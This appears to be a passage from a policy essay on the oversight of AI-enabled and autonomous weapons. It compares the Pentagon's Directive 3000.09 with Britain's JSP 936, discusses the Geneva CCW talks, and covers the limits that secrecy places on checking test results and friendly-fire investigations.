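Ten projects are too few to give a reliable rate for the whole department, and some were at an early stage. Finding a risk is also a good sign, because every weapon has risks. The answers about monitoring are more worrying, because Directive 3000.09 requires a monitoring plan before a weapon that needs senior review enters service. The broader principles come from a 2021 memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, told NPR that the memo is not a formal department instruction. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations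 on staffing and on the council's duties but had not carried them out by 22 October.

### The British approach

The United Kingdom's main policy on military AI is Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. It covers AI across defence, including decision-support systems as well as weapons. Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapons, but it includes those without machine learning.

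The Cove summarises the November 2024 version of the British standard as "appropriate human oversight". A related Ministry of Defence policy aims for "meaningful human control", achieved through whatever human involvement suits the context. These phrases allow about as much discretion as the American "appropriate levels of human judgment". None of them specifies how many wrong labels an operator must catch.

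The more useful difference is that the UK already requires safety cases for military equipment, so a British version of the battery would need a written argument connecting its tests to a claim of acceptable safety. But the Nimrod had a safety case too, so the requirement's value depends on how well people write and check the case.

### What Geneva could add

Governments have spent 12 years discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty framework for excessively injurious or indiscriminate weapons. In early September 2026 they agreed on a text that describes autonomous weapons and the limits that should apply to them. Hindustan Times reported in October that the text was still unpublished.

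The convention's 128 member states were due to meet from 16 to 20 November to discuss whether to negotiate binding rules. They work by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. Even if they agreed to negotiate, that would not limit weapons already in use.

The convention offers little direct protection against friendly fire. Its rules on indiscriminate weapons protect civilians, and its rules on excessive injury protect soldiers from particular kinds of harm, but neither set of rules stops an army from shooting its own troops by mistake. A weapon that could perfectly distinguish tanks from school buses would protect civilians well but might still attack friendly tanks.

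Some limits would protect both civilians and friendly soldiers, such as restrictions on where and for how long a weapon may search, or a requirement that operators be able to switch it off. Armies also have strong reasons to avoid killing their own soldiers, which may be why diplomats concentrate on civilians. Armies have weaker reasons to protect the soldiers of a small ally whose vehicles are missing from the training data.

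Checking compliance with a treaty would be difficult because a drone that needs an operator to choose its target can have the same airframe, camera and computer as one that selects its own. They differ in software, which inspectors may be able to read only if they recover the wreckage and its memory is not encrypted, as at Zaporizhzhia.

### Checking when the results are secret

Armed forces have good reasons to classify some test results, because an enemy who learned which shapes or signals a model treats as friendly could imitate them. But secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a weapon met the rules.

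The Pentagon can keep secret even whether it has reviewed a weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited evidence that, as of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review created by the 2012 directive, and a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual weapons in January 2023. Later that year, DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials still would not discuss which weapons had been or would be reviewed. The public therefore cannot tell whether the process has ever stopped an unsafe weapon.

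People with security clearances can check more. The independent test office can examine results, GAO can ask programmes for documents, and members of Congress can request classified briefings. But the test office has lost about half its staff, GAO's survey relied partly on what officials chose to tell it, and few members of Congress have the time or training to question a test design. The directive gives allied air forces no right to see the results, even though their crews may fly past the weapon.

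Much of the useful information would be of little help to an enemy. The Pentagon could publish how many independent friendly encounters a test included, whether it covered allied aircraft, and whether crews faced hidden IFF faults, without revealing which features the model uses to identify targets. It could also show cleared allied officers the results for their own aircraft.

Public disclosure after accidents has varied widely. The Ministry of Defence published a detailed summary of the Tornado inquiry, but the Defense Science Board released only a short summary of its Patriot report. The Navy took about a year to release its redacted *Gettysburg* investigation, and the Army's findings on Tower 22 became public because a newspaper obtained them. The US military has not publicly explained the loss of the three F-15Es over Kuwait.

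People using older automation shot down the friendly aircraft in those cases, except in Kuwait, where a fighter pilot reportedly did. Friendly fire from a machine-learning weapon would be harder to investigate, because the cause might be in the training data or in one version of the model. The directive requires technology and data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit, which should help military investigators if programmes comply, but it does not require anyone to publish the findings. The US military also cannot say which of its airstrikes used AI, so in some cases there may be no record to release.
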